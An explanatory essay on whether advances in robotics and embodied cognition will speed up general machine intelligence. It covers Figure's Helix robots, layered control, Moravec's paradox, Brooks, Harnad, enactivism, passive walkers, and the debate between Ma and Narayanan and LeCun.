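# Robotics progress, embodied cognition and the growth of machine capability

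## What is claimed about robots and general intelligence

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. In recent years robots have become much better at recognising objects, handling them and controlling their own bodies, largely because engineers now run them with neural networks instead of hand-written rules. Some researchers expect this progress to hasten general machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The idea goes back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing described two ways to build a thinking machine. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other was to give the machine good sense organs and teach it roughly as one teaches a child. He recommended trying both.

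### Loading a dishwasher

Loading a dishwasher is easy for most people and hard for a robot, because it combines several problems at once. *Perception* means working out what is there from camera images and other sensor readings, such as which plate is on top of the pile, which way a glass faces, and where the rack has a free slot. *Manipulation* means moving objects by touching them. The robot has to separate stacked plates, pass a glass from one hand to the other, and hold a slippery dish firmly without breaking it. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, an account by the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, reports that the rack allows errors on the scale of a centimetre and that every load is different. *Control* means turning an intended movement into forces at the motors, many times a second. A robot on legs also has to stay upright when lifting a plate shifts its balance, and adjust to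 how each step changes what its arms can reach.

On January 27, 2026, Figure released a video of a robot running its Helix 02 model, as Ngo (2026) reported in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. The robot walked to a dishwasher, unloaded it, put the dishes in cabinets across the kitchen, reloaded the machine and started it. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the run took four minutes and 61 separate actions without human help, and the robot shut a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. One filmed run shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it would succeed in that kitchen, let alone in another one.

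Any robot of this kind runs a loop. It takes sensor readings, selects an action, carries it out and takes new readings, which reflect what the action did. If a plate slips, the new readings register the slip and the robot can grip again. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses that this loop closes through the physical world and not inside the machine. If the robot breaks a glass, nobody can restart the kitchen from a saved state, as they could with a simulator.

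### How a robot learns what to do

A robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into its next action. A policy π takes an observation *o* (images, joint angles, touch readings) and usually a goal *g*, such as "put the bowls in the lower rack", and returns an action *a* = π(*o*, *g*), such as a target angle for each joint. Today the policy is usually a neural network that learns from demonstrations or from reward. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes these two sources of experience.

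A *demonstration* is a recording of the task done properly. Often a person drives the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) while a computer stores each observation with the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the network until its actions come close to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising the average squared difference between them. Figure's *Helix*, which describes the predecessor of Helix 02, reports a training set of about 500 hours of teleoperated behaviour.

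A known weakness of copying demonstrations is that a small error puts the robot in a situation no demonstration covers. Its next action is then likely to be worse, and the errors compound. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, describes an early remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner got into, and training continues with these examples added to the data.

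*Reinforcement learning* does not require recordings of correct actions. Designers specify a reward, a number that is high when things go well, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total reward expected over time. For a walking robot, the reward might rise with distance covered and drop sharply after a fall. This method takes many trials, which is a problem for a real robot because it runs only in real time, wears out and breaks things.

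Robots can be trained in *simulation*, in which software computes how a virtual robot and its surroundings would move. Many copies can practise at once, and falls damage no hardware. Skild AI, a robotics company, trained its S1 model to play soccer with drills based on human movement, followed by more than 140 years of simulated self-play, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer Through More Than 140 Years of Simulated* (2026). No simulator reproduces friction and contact exactly, so a control policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Engineers commonly respond by randomly varying the simulated conditions, hoping that real conditions will fall within the range covered in training.

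These methods can be combined. A policy can start from demonstrations and improve through reward, and one robot can use several policies trained in different ways.

### Three layers at three speeds

A large model that interprets scenes and instructions is too slow to control a robot's fingers. In the original Helix, it ran seven to nine times a second (7–9 Hz), and a plate can slip a long way in a tenth of a second. Small policies are fast enough but have much less general knowledge, so many designers combine the two in layers.

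At the top, *System 2* interprets the scene and the request and sets the next goal, for example "carry the bowls to the counter". *System 1* is a faster learned policy that turns this goal and the latest sensor readings into movements. *System 0* keeps the robot balanced and drives the joints towards the positions that System 1 outputs. The names System 1 and System 2 come from dual-process theories in psychology, which contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow deliberation. In Helix 02, Figure runs System 1 at 200 Hz and System 0 at 1,000 Hz, but gives no rate for System 2. The upper two layers can run without waiting for each other. In the original Helix, System 2 kept overwriting a list of numbers that encoded the current intention, and System 1 read the latest version.

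Other robots divide the work in similar ways at other speeds. *GR00T N1* (2025), an open model for humanoids, has a vision-language module above a movement module, which run at 10 Hz and 120 Hz according to Qin and colleagues. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a reasoning model with a *vision-language-action model*. Engineers make this kind of policy by training a model of images and text further on robot data until it outputs movements. The humanoid in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) has a control policy at 50 Hz above a low-level interface at 500 Hz. Roughly, System 2 works at up to about 10 Hz, System 1 at tens of Hz to about 200 Hz, and System 0 at several hundred Hz or more.

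The labels System 0 and System 1 mean different things in different projects. Figure's System 0 is a neural network, whereas Qin and colleagues reserve the name for control that engineers derive from equations. In *HODAgent* (2026), System 0 is again largely learned, but System 1 is a planner that divides a request to walk some distance into short, bounded movements. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) also warns against inferring reaction time from a controller's frequency, because a controller that issues commands 1,000 times a second may still react late if the touch signal takes a long time to reach it.

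Animals also have layers of this sort. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. The reflex is very fast, while the cerebellum slowly recalibrates it when something changes, such as when a person starts wearing glasses. Most robots, however, have a fixed hierarchy that engineers design by hand.

### Two links in one claim

The claim that robots will speed up general AI rests on two separate claims. The first is that advances in robotics produce machines with *embodied cognition*, meaning that perception, reasoning and action are joined in one loop. The second is that embodied cognition in machines speeds up the development of general machine intelligence. In philosophy and psychology, the term refers to a family of theories on which thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world.

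Progress in robotics is not always progress in embodied cognition. A factory arm that repeats a stored path more accurately is an advance in robotics, but it involves hardly any cognition. *Physical AI* sets a demanding test, in which the body and its history of interaction must materially shape the ability in question, and attaching sensors and motors is not enough. A robot might load dishwashers well and still fail this test if its knowledge of kitchens comes almost entirely from text and pictures on the internet and its body merely carries out instructions.

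Robots could learn a great deal about weight, friction and balance through their bodies without any of it helping a machine to prove a theorem or write a program. In that case, robotics would produce embodied cognition but contribute nothing to general intelligence.

It is also possible that acting in a world is an excellent way to acquire general intelligence but that actual robots contribute little, either because they mostly copy people or because simulated creatures get the same benefit with fewer resources. So a robot that copes with an unfamiliar kitchen is evidence about robotics, and perhaps about embodied cognition. Evidence that embodied cognition speeds up general AI has to come from tasks that don't involve the robot.

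### What "embodiment" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "embodiment" in several senses. The most demanding sense requires a physical body, with motors, sensors and material parts that wear, slip and collide. Researchers also use the word for bodies that exist only in software. *Physical AI* notes that the field of embodied AI has long included virtual agents that navigate simulated buildings. Such an agent's actions have only the consequences that its simulator can compute.

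A looser use of the term covers recordings made by bodies, above all video filmed from the viewpoint of a person doing a task. Figure, for example, trains Helix 2.5, the successor to Helix 02, on recordings of human activity from more than 90,000 contributors a week, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). A model trained on recordings can learn from a great deal of physical behaviour but causes none of it. According to the Shanghai monograph, a robot that acts can pair each observation with its own command, its joint readings and the change that followed, and passive video lacks that pairing.

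In its loosest use, "embodied" describes any system that acts and uses the resulting feedback to guide its next action. An adaptive traffic system that measures congestion and retimes the signals qualifies, even though its sensors and lights are spread over a city. So does a software agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message, though it has no body.

Strictly, embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system senses and changes its surroundings. Arguments about robots often rely on recordings or on feedback loops without a body, which fall outside this definition. The implications for robotics depend on which kind of embodiment an argument requires. If a simulated body is enough, general AI could benefit from embodiment without better hardware. If recordings are enough, people could make them with head-mounted cameras. If any feedback loop is enough,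 coding agents already qualify, and the claim is no longer specific to robots. Progress in robotics is indispensable only if the argument requires physical contact with real objects.

### Moravec's paradox

For decades most people in AI expected robots to arrive late. The usual reason is *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks easy for people are hard for computers, and vice versa. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The standard example is chess, where a machine that beats grandmasters may be unable to pick up the pieces.

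Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Sensing and moving have had about a billion years to develop, and they work so well that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and said it works only because much older, unconscious skills support it.

People who think robots are a sideshow and people who think they are essential to general intelligence can both start from this explanation. If reasoning is a recent and fairly simple addition, engineers can build it separately and leave robotics, the hard problem, until last. But if reasoning works only on top of sensing and moving, a machine without them should be missing something important.

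*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* rejects the paradox, arguing that nobody has tested it and that it looks true because of what AI researchers choose to work on. Thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers give little attention to either kind, so the tasks that remain are bound to suggest that what is easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa. Computer vision was also once an example of the paradox, until deep learning transformed the field around 2012 and 2013.

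This is a good objection to the paradox as a law, and the vision example shows that the paradox can be badly misleading as a forecast. The objection is weaker against the narrower observation that bodily skills have been slow to develop. *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that neither of two roboticists with long experience of leading humanoid robots would say yes when asked whether those machines could handle any stairs or doorway.

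### Four views and where they part

One view is that general intelligence needs a body, because words and symbols get their meaning from interaction with the things they stand for. A milder view is that physical experience will speed up AI progress but isn't necessary. *Physical AI* takes a position of this kind, calling work in the physical world one important path to general intelligence, alongside mathematical reasoning, scientific discovery and social interaction. A third view is that advances in general AI models improve robots more than robotics improves AI. A fourth is that robots still lack the data and the sense of touch to matter much, though they might eventually.

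Some of these views are compatible. A person can believe that general AI has helped robotics so far and that robotics will help general AI later. But the views differ on several questions that evidence can at least partly settle.

The argument that robots lack the data to matter depends on how far they generalise. It is considerably weaker if a policy trained in some kitchens works in most others, but it holds if each new home needs new recordings.

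The layered designs above assume that somebody has trained a movement policy for the robot. *RoboMATCH* (2026) points out that a general-purpose model which outputs actions directly has no such layer and does not fit a fixed timetable. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can already command a robot's gripper without task-specific training. Robotics looks more like a by-product of general AI as such models become able to do more on their own.

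The question most directly relevant to the link between embodied cognition and general intelligence is whether physical training improves thinking in other areas. The milder view about physical experience depends on the answer. The view that a body is necessary is harder to test this way, because its defenders can reply that no robot has yet had the right kind of experience. A system that became generally intelligent without a body would be stronger evidence against that view, but it would be compatible with the milder one.

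Robots might speed up AI progress by building data centres or running laboratory experiments, even if nothing they learn is ever passed on to another model. This effect would depend on the robots' cost and reliability, not on embodied cognition.

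## The view that general intelligence needs a body

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, developed the best-known engineering version of this view. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued against the *symbol system hypothesis*, which holds that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. On that hypothesis, a robot's camera and motors are peripheral to its intelligence. One module turns the scene into symbols such as "box" and "banana", a central reasoner works out what to do with them, and another module moves the limbs. Brooks objected that no single description of a scene suits every purpose. A monkey trying to reach some bananas needs to know where the box is, while a monkey deciding whether the bananas are rotten needs different information.

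Rodney Brooks's *physical grounding hypothesis* requires an intelligent system to tie its representations to the physical world. It must get all its knowledge through sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output don't count. His slogan was that "the world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date and leaves out no detail. A robot that looks often enough has little need for an internal map. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he went further and argued that explicit internal models get in the way at simple levels of intelligence.

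Herbert, one of his robots, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans from desks. Its behaviour modules exchanged no messages. After one module had lined the robot up with a can, the arm began to move because wheel sensors showed that the robot had stopped. The hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, Herbert took it away as if it had found the can itself.

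Like Moravec, Brooks argued from evolution that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move around and sense well enough to survive. He acknowledged that evolution could also be read as showing that symbols were the key invention, because progress sped up once they appeared, and that engineers could therefore start with symbols. He replied that symbol-based mobile robots performed worse than his own. This was reasonable evidence about robots in 1990, but it is weak evidence about intelligence used for anything other than controlling a robot. Many of today's leading robots also depart from his approach, because they use vision-language-action models, which get much of their general knowledge from text and pictures.

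Brooks called his hypothesis empirical, and he still defends the general idea. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a recent post in which Brooks republished his 2011 paper *The Case for Embodied Intelligence*. However, Brooks has also become a critic of claims about humanoid dexterity.

### Harnad's dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad started from meaning rather than robots. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one meaningless string using other meaningless strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Code-breakers sometimes decipher an unknown language, but they can draw on a first language and experience of the world. A purely symbolic computer has neither, so its symbols, like the words in a book, have meaning only for the people who read them.

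Harnad did not think that plugging in a camera would fix this, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. In his solution, the system first forms *iconic representations*, which are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and uses them to judge how alike two horses look. It then learns *categorical representations*, which keep only the features that separate horses from mules, giraffes and stones, and the word "horse" becomes the name of that category. Further words can be defined using the first ones. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at first sight. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the features that distinguish each category.

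This solution needs senses, but it may not need limbs. A network that has never moved can learn from photographs to tell horses from mules, which gives it something close to a categorical representation. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) sets a stricter standard. A chatbot might be indistinguishable from a person in conversation, but he reserves direct grounding for a robot that is also indistinguishable in what it can do physically and whose words are connected to those abilities. He thinks verbal definitions can pass on meaning, but that they depend on words somebody has grounded directly.

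The philosopher John Searle objects that a robot's body doesn't help either. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling characters, without understanding any of them. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) applies this argument to a robot with a camera and arms, where the camera's input and the commands to the arms are still meaningless symbols to the computer inside. Harnad replies that Searle could run a chatbot's program himself but could not become the robot that way, because sensing and moving are physical processes and not just programs. This reply stops Searle's thought experiment from applying to robots, but it doesn't show that the robot understands anything.

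It is also unclear whether Harnad's dictionary analogy describes current AI. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, whereas Searle meant his to cover neural networks too. The grounding argument makes a persuasive case that symbols need some link to what they stand for. A body that senses and acts can provide that link, but Harnad's 1990 paper doesn't rule out other ways.

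### Two meanings of "needs"

Brooks and Harnad can both be read as making a *causal* claim, that an intelligent system has to develop through a body or get its meanings through one. The stronger *constitutive* claim is that bodily activity is part of thinking, as moving one's legs is part of walking.

Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in Perception*, gives the example of a boxer whose training causes a good punch, though how well the punch works doesn't depend on how the boxer learned it. Many people think of perception and action in this way, with perception as input, action as output and thought in between. Noë argues that nobody can separate the three, even in principle.

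Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made a constitutive claim about the mind as a whole in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They called cognition *enaction*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, this means that an organism's activity, shaped by its history of interactions, brings forth what is significant to it. A common example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar, which is food only in relation to a creature that has to feed itself. Thompson's essay *Sensorimotor Subjectivity* (2012) lists three kinds of bodily activity that make up mental life: regulating one's own body, perceiving and acting, and dealing with other people.

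Paralysis is a problem for the constitutive claim. A stroke left the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby almost completely paralysed but still able to think, and he wrote a book by blinking one eyelid to select letters. An enactivist can answer that his body was still regulating itself and that he could still see, blink and feel. But this answer makes being alive the requirement, rather than skilled movement. If general intelligence requires life, a robot that loads dishwashers lacks it nearly as completely as a chatbot does, and better robots would bring general intelligence no closer. Bauby is not a counterexample to the causal claim, because he had moved normally for more than 40 years before the stroke.

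The two claims lead to different predictions about machines. Suppose engineers train a neural network in a robot for years and then copy it to a server with no sensors or motors. The network should reason as well as before if the body was only a cause of its intelligence, but it should lose some of that intelligence if bodily activity was part of the thinking.

### Bodies that do part of the computing

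In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006), Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard described the constitutive idea in mechanical terms. A body's shape and materials can do work that a controller would otherwise have to do, which researchers call *morphological computation*. For instance, a soft gripper bends around an egg without the controller having to calculate the egg's outline.

Passive walkers are a good example because the mathematics is simple. In *Passive Dynamic Walking* (1990), the engineer Tad McGeer described two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor and no computer. Their simplest relative is a wheel with spokes and no rim. Let each spoke have length *L* and no mass, put all the mass *m* at the hub, and call the angle between neighbouring spokes 2α and the slope γ. The hub swings over the planted spoke like an upside-down pendulum until the next spoke hits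 the ground. Let ω be the angular speed just before that impact. The new spoke stops any motion along its own length, so the angular speed drops to ω cos 2α. During the next step the hub descends by 2*L* sin α sin γ and gains energy 2*mgL* sin α sin γ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Just before the following impact, therefore,

ω²(next) = cos²(2α) · ω² + (4*g*/*L*) sin α sin γ.

The wheel has a steady speed ω\* at which each step's gain equals the loss at impact. Subtracting the steady case from the general one gives

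ω²(next) − ω\*² = cos²(2α) · (ω² − ω\*²).

With spokes 30 degrees apart, cos²(2α) is 0.75, so each step removes a quarter of any error in the squared speed. Ten steps after a push, about 6% of the error remains, as long as the wheel keeps enough speed to get over each spoke. The wheel's geometry corrects the error without the speed sensor, target speed and correction rule that an engineer could use to get the same result.

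Several contributors to *NeuroAI and Beyond* make the same point about animals. Michael Bennington notes that the body can carry out low-level control outside the central nervous system, and Bing Brunton argues that good mechanics greatly simplify the brain's task. The constitutive claim is therefore plausible for walking, because the legs are part of the controller. However, the wheel handles only one kind of disturbance on one kind of slope, and it has no goals. The one-line equation above also reproduces its behaviour, so a simulated body could give a simulated creature the same help.

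It is harder to show that *thinking* works like this. Robohub's *Why Intelligence Requires Both Body and Brain* gives the example of experienced players of Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes together. They play faster by rotating the shapes on the screen to see where each one fits, instead of only imagining the rotation. Part of the problem-solving does happen outside the head, but it happens inside a computer game, where a program with no body could do the same.

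### Kittens and a humanoid

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that people often cite as evidence that perception depends on action. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs in a drum with striped walls for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked. The other rode in a small gondola, which bars and chains moved to match the walker's movements, so that both saw roughly the same thing. After about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens did not reliably do these things until they had spent two days running freely in a lit room.

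The kittens differed in whether their own movement changed what they saw, not in whether they had a body. The result supports training on actions paired with their consequences, and it suggests that watching video may be a poor way to learn to control movement. It doesn't show that the movement must be physical, since an agent in a simulator can also see the results of its own actions. Held and Hein also didn't measure anything like reasoning. The carried kittens may instead have done worse because they paid less attention, or because they learned that moving their legs had no effect on the view.

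MIT's Cog project tried to test the idea more directly. Brooks and colleagues began it in 1993, on the theory that humanlike intelligence would need a humanlike body and a long period of interaction with people. Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, and its builders hoped to take it through stages modelled on infancy. It learned to reach for things it saw, and it could turn a crank and play with a Slinky. In a later experiment, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog push objects on a table. Parts that moved together when the arm hit them probably belonged to one object, so Cog could separate the object from the background without a person labelling it.

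The project wound down in the early 2000s, and Cog never came close to a child's general abilities. This counts against the optimistic idea that a humanlike body and simple learning methods would be enough. It isn't much evidence against the claim that a body is necessary, because Cog's computers, hands and learning algorithms were all weak by later standards. The pushing experiment shows how much a body can help, since Cog easily got useful information by acting. But a body may not be essential, because vision systems have since learned to separate objects from backgrounds using large collections of labelled images.

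### The argument from known minds

Neuroscientists and engineers restated the view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a workshop in August 2025. Its main argument is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent, people and other animals, have bodies. It adds that if intelligence means adapting to a complex and changing environment, then octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees have it too, and human abilities are continuous with theirs. The participants therefore hypothesise that embodiment is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. They suggest it may be what turns the *simulated* general intelligence that language models may already show into *actual* general intelligence.

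The hypothesis covers more than robots. Under the workshop's definition, an embodied system must be autonomous, have a body with physical constraints, sense and act on its surroundings, and keep its identity over time. It may be physical, biological or simulated, so a virtual animal in a good physics simulator would qualify.

The argument from animals is weak because all known intelligent animals are products of evolution, which makes only organisms. They would all have bodies whether or not intelligence required one, so the fact that they do gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The same argument would also show that intelligence requires cells, since all these animals have them.

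In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) treats human intelligence as a sample of one and asks whether each of its features is necessary for any general intelligence or just happens to be found in humans. Including other animals makes the sample larger. Octopuses and chimpanzees reached complex behaviour by very different routes, which is decent evidence that controlling a body is a good way to become intelligent, but can't show that it is the only way.

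A better test would include a candidate without a body, as Pothos and Widdows (2025) do in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They hold that humanity's greatest achievements required language together with invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They argue that animals lack only complex language from this list, while chatbots lack embodiment and apparently awareness. But chatbots differ from people in other ways too. Christopher Kanan writes in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that they do not learn continually from experience and that they think only when prompted. If a chatbot falls short, it is therefore unclear which difference is responsible.

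The distinction between simulated and actual intelligence can also make the hypothesis impossible to refute. Systems without bodies have designed new algorithms and predicted the structures of proteins, but if every such success counts as merely simulated intelligence, none could be evidence against the hypothesis. Kanan names abilities that he expects of humanlike AI and finds missing in language models, such as continual learning, a stable model of oneself and the pursuit of one's own goals. A system that had all of these without a body would be a counterexample.

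Two other contributors describe what a body would supply. Joe Paton asks how a language model could understand the word "grasp" if it has never grasped anything. Michael Stryker argues that language models have no model of the world, whereas robots must deal with space, time and lasting objects to work at all. But he doubts whether robots will learn about causes more generally. His premise about language models is also disputed, since Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that models trained on text represent space and time internally. Steven Zucker thinks the consensus may reflect "success in the animal kingdom and frustration in the LLM kingdom".

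### Ma and Narayanan's reply

Ma and Narayanan (January 2026) give the most direct reply in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They accept that symbols need grounding but deny that grounding requires a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent, causal values based on things outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They define an agent as anything that continuously senses and acts in an environment, which may be digital.

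They then define intelligence as having four properties, which they drew from five established definitions. The argument takes the properties one at a time.

*Motivation* requires ranking some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so something outside the symbols must provide it, though not necessarily hunger or fear. Ma and Narayanan regard survival as just a very difficult, long-term goal in a complicated environment, and think a sufficiently complex digital goal could play the same role.

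In their view, prediction does not require grounding. Language models predict text extremely well from its statistics, whether or not the models understand the words.

Understanding causality requires interaction, because an agent has to find out which changes its own actions produce. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it doesn't have to be physical. Coding agents, for instance, can learn about cause and effect from failed tests.

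*Learning from experience* requires a way to tell better states from worse ones, which grounding supplies, and a method for reaching the better ones. Reinforcement learning provides the method and has already produced superhuman play at chess and Go without a body.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't require a body because none of its properties does. They illustrate this with a language model that lives on a server, browses the internet, writes its own tools and has to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small software products, measure which earns the most and do more of that. A human helper carries out physical or legal steps on request, such as verifying an identity, but contributes no ideas.

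They also answer several objections. One is that computers are physical objects too. They reply that one can swap the hardware without changing the result of the computation, which is true of a program on a server but not of a passive walker, whose legs are part of how it works. Another objection is that digital environments carry too little information. They reply that samples can capture a continuous signal completely if the sampling rate is more than twice the signal's highest frequency. This answer covers recording a signal, but the kittens' advantage lay in producing the signal by moving. They concede that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, such as a feel for weight and balance, but argue that general intelligence can do without that intuition.

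### How much the definition decides

All four properties describe what a system can do, not what it is made of. An enactivist who thinks cognition is the activity of a living body would reject the definition from the start. Against that opponent, Ma and Narayanan do assume most of their conclusion, and they acknowledge that other definitions could lead to different conclusions. *Symbols, patterns, and behavior*, an essay on the same questions, recommends giving up on defining intelligence and asking instead how a particular behaviour comes about, which would make much of the dispute empirical.

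The reply isn't circular against Brooks, though, because he could accept all four properties and still predict that only physical robots will acquire them to a high degree. Examples of learning and planning in digital environments are relevant to that prediction. They show that a system without a body can have each property in some form, but not that one such system can have all four across a wide range of situations. A Go program that learns from experience, for example, learns only about Go.

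Ma and Narayanan's treatment of physical intuition widens this gap. They describe intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so a digital agent needs no feel for physical things. By that standard, a Go program is also intelligent, because it has mastered its board. But one of the five definitions they set out to satisfy, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures success across a *wide range* of environments. If that range includes kitchens and building sites, physical competence matters. An agent might still gain that competence from video or simulation, but Ma and Narayanan would need to show this instead of setting the question aside.

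Their money-making agent also depends partly on bodies. A person acts for it in the physical world, and the language it thinks in comes from people who learned many of their words by seeing and handling things. Harnad would say that its grounding is parasitic on theirs. This description is fair but less damaging than it sounds, because borrowed grounding may be enough for the agent to do its work. If so, intelligence would depend on bodies somewhere in its history without the agent having one.

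Part of the disagreement is verbal. A simulated animal counts as embodied for the workshop and as digital for Ma and Narayanan, so if one became generally intelligent, both sides could claim to have been right. They clearly disagree only about agents with no body at all, such as the one on the server. Ma and Narayanan deny that a body is necessary, but they concede that AI will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because a sufficiently rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to build.

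## The view that physical experience will speed up general AI

Researchers who hold the milder view, that physical experience helps AI but isn't necessary, think it would teach a machine things it would otherwise learn slowly or not at all. They disagree about what those things are, and some of their arguments support using cameras or software at least as strongly as using robots.

### Who holds the view

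Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company that builds *world models*. A world model, as he uses the term, predicts the next state of a scene from its current state and a possible action, so a machine can compare plans before it moves. AMI Labs says on its website that "real intelligence does not start in language. It starts in the world." But LeCun doesn't insist on a physical body. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which "could be simulated" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

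David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI developers will soon run out of human-made data good enough to improve a strong model. They also argue that a system that only imitates people can't discover what people don't know. An agent that learns from its own interactions, they say, keeps producing new data, which improves as the agent does. Few of their examples involve robots. They describe a health assistant that reads a user's heart rate from a wearable device, a language tutor that follows one student for years, and a science agent that might operate a telescope or a laboratory arm. Silver has since started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. According to its investor Sequoia Capital, it trains agents without any human data.

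The two camps disagree about method. Silver and Sutton would rely mainly on reinforcement learning, while LeCun advises researchers to plan with a world model instead and use reinforcement learning only for corrections when a plan doesn't have the predicted result.

Robot developers have been more cautious. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's research on avatars, smart glasses and robots. It gives two main reasons for giving AI a body: the AI can then act in the physical world, and users trust it more. It also mentions that embodied agents might learn and develop as humans do, a possibility researchers are still exploring. The paper is not an independent endorsement of LeCun's view, because two contributors, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik, have written with him on the same subject, and Pascale Fung now works at LeCun's AMI Labs.

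### More data

LeCun's best-known argument compares what a young child sees with what a language model reads. He gave one version in the 2024 podcast and another, with different figures, in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University (LeCun, 2026). The totals and ratios below follow from his factors.

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens (word fragments) | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
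| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Bytes of text** | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Bytes per second from both eyes | 20 million | 2 million |
| **Bytes of vision** | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | about 58 | about 1.3 |

LeCun's arithmetic is sound. Sixteen thousand hours is about 11 hours a day, or 57.6 million seconds. His slide gives 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes, while exact multiplication gives 1.15 × 10¹⁴. His claim that a person would need 400,000 years to read the text is also correct if the person reads 250 words a minute for nine hours a day.

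The conclusion is less secure. In two years the child's lead shrank from a factor of 58 to 1.3, mostly because LeCun cut his estimate of the optic nerves' data rate to a tenth of its earlier value. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had already checked the 2024 figure and cited a source that implied about 2 million bytes per second instead of 20 million. On the new figures, a model that reads 40 trillion tokens has taken in more bytes than the child. LeCun can still say that the two amounts are similar, and that the child's data contains much about the physical world that nobody writes down.

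A more basic objection is that counting bytes does not measure information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects estimates of the gap between the two. A CD-quality recording delivers 705,600 bits per second to an ear, but the speech in it carries only about 39 bits per second. Vision is also highly redundant, because neighbouring points in a scene and successive moments look alike. *The restless brain*, a neuroscience article, estimates that a million bits per second leave the retina but only 10,000 reach the input layer of the visual cortex. At that lower rate, a four-year-old has taken in about 72 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the amount in the text. Text is redundant too, but far less so.

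LeCun answers that redundancy is useful. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports him making the same comparison in Paris in 2026 and saying that video is repetitive but dense with evidence of how the world works. Some redundancy does help, because a learner finds patterns only in data that is partly predictable. A stream of random numbers can't be compressed, but it would teach a learner nothing. So neither raw bytes nor compressed bits measure how much a learner improves by seeing the data, which is what matters.

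People who grow up blind are a harder problem for the argument. In a discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* on the forum LessWrong, one contributor says that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people. One estimate in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* is that touch carries a tenth as much data as vision, and hearing a hundredth. By that estimate, a blind child receives roughly a tenth of a sighted child's sensory data yet becomes just as intelligent, so the quantity of data can't be what makes the difference. Blind children still touch things, move around and perceive the effects of their actions through other senses, so their case doesn't count against the other mechanisms.

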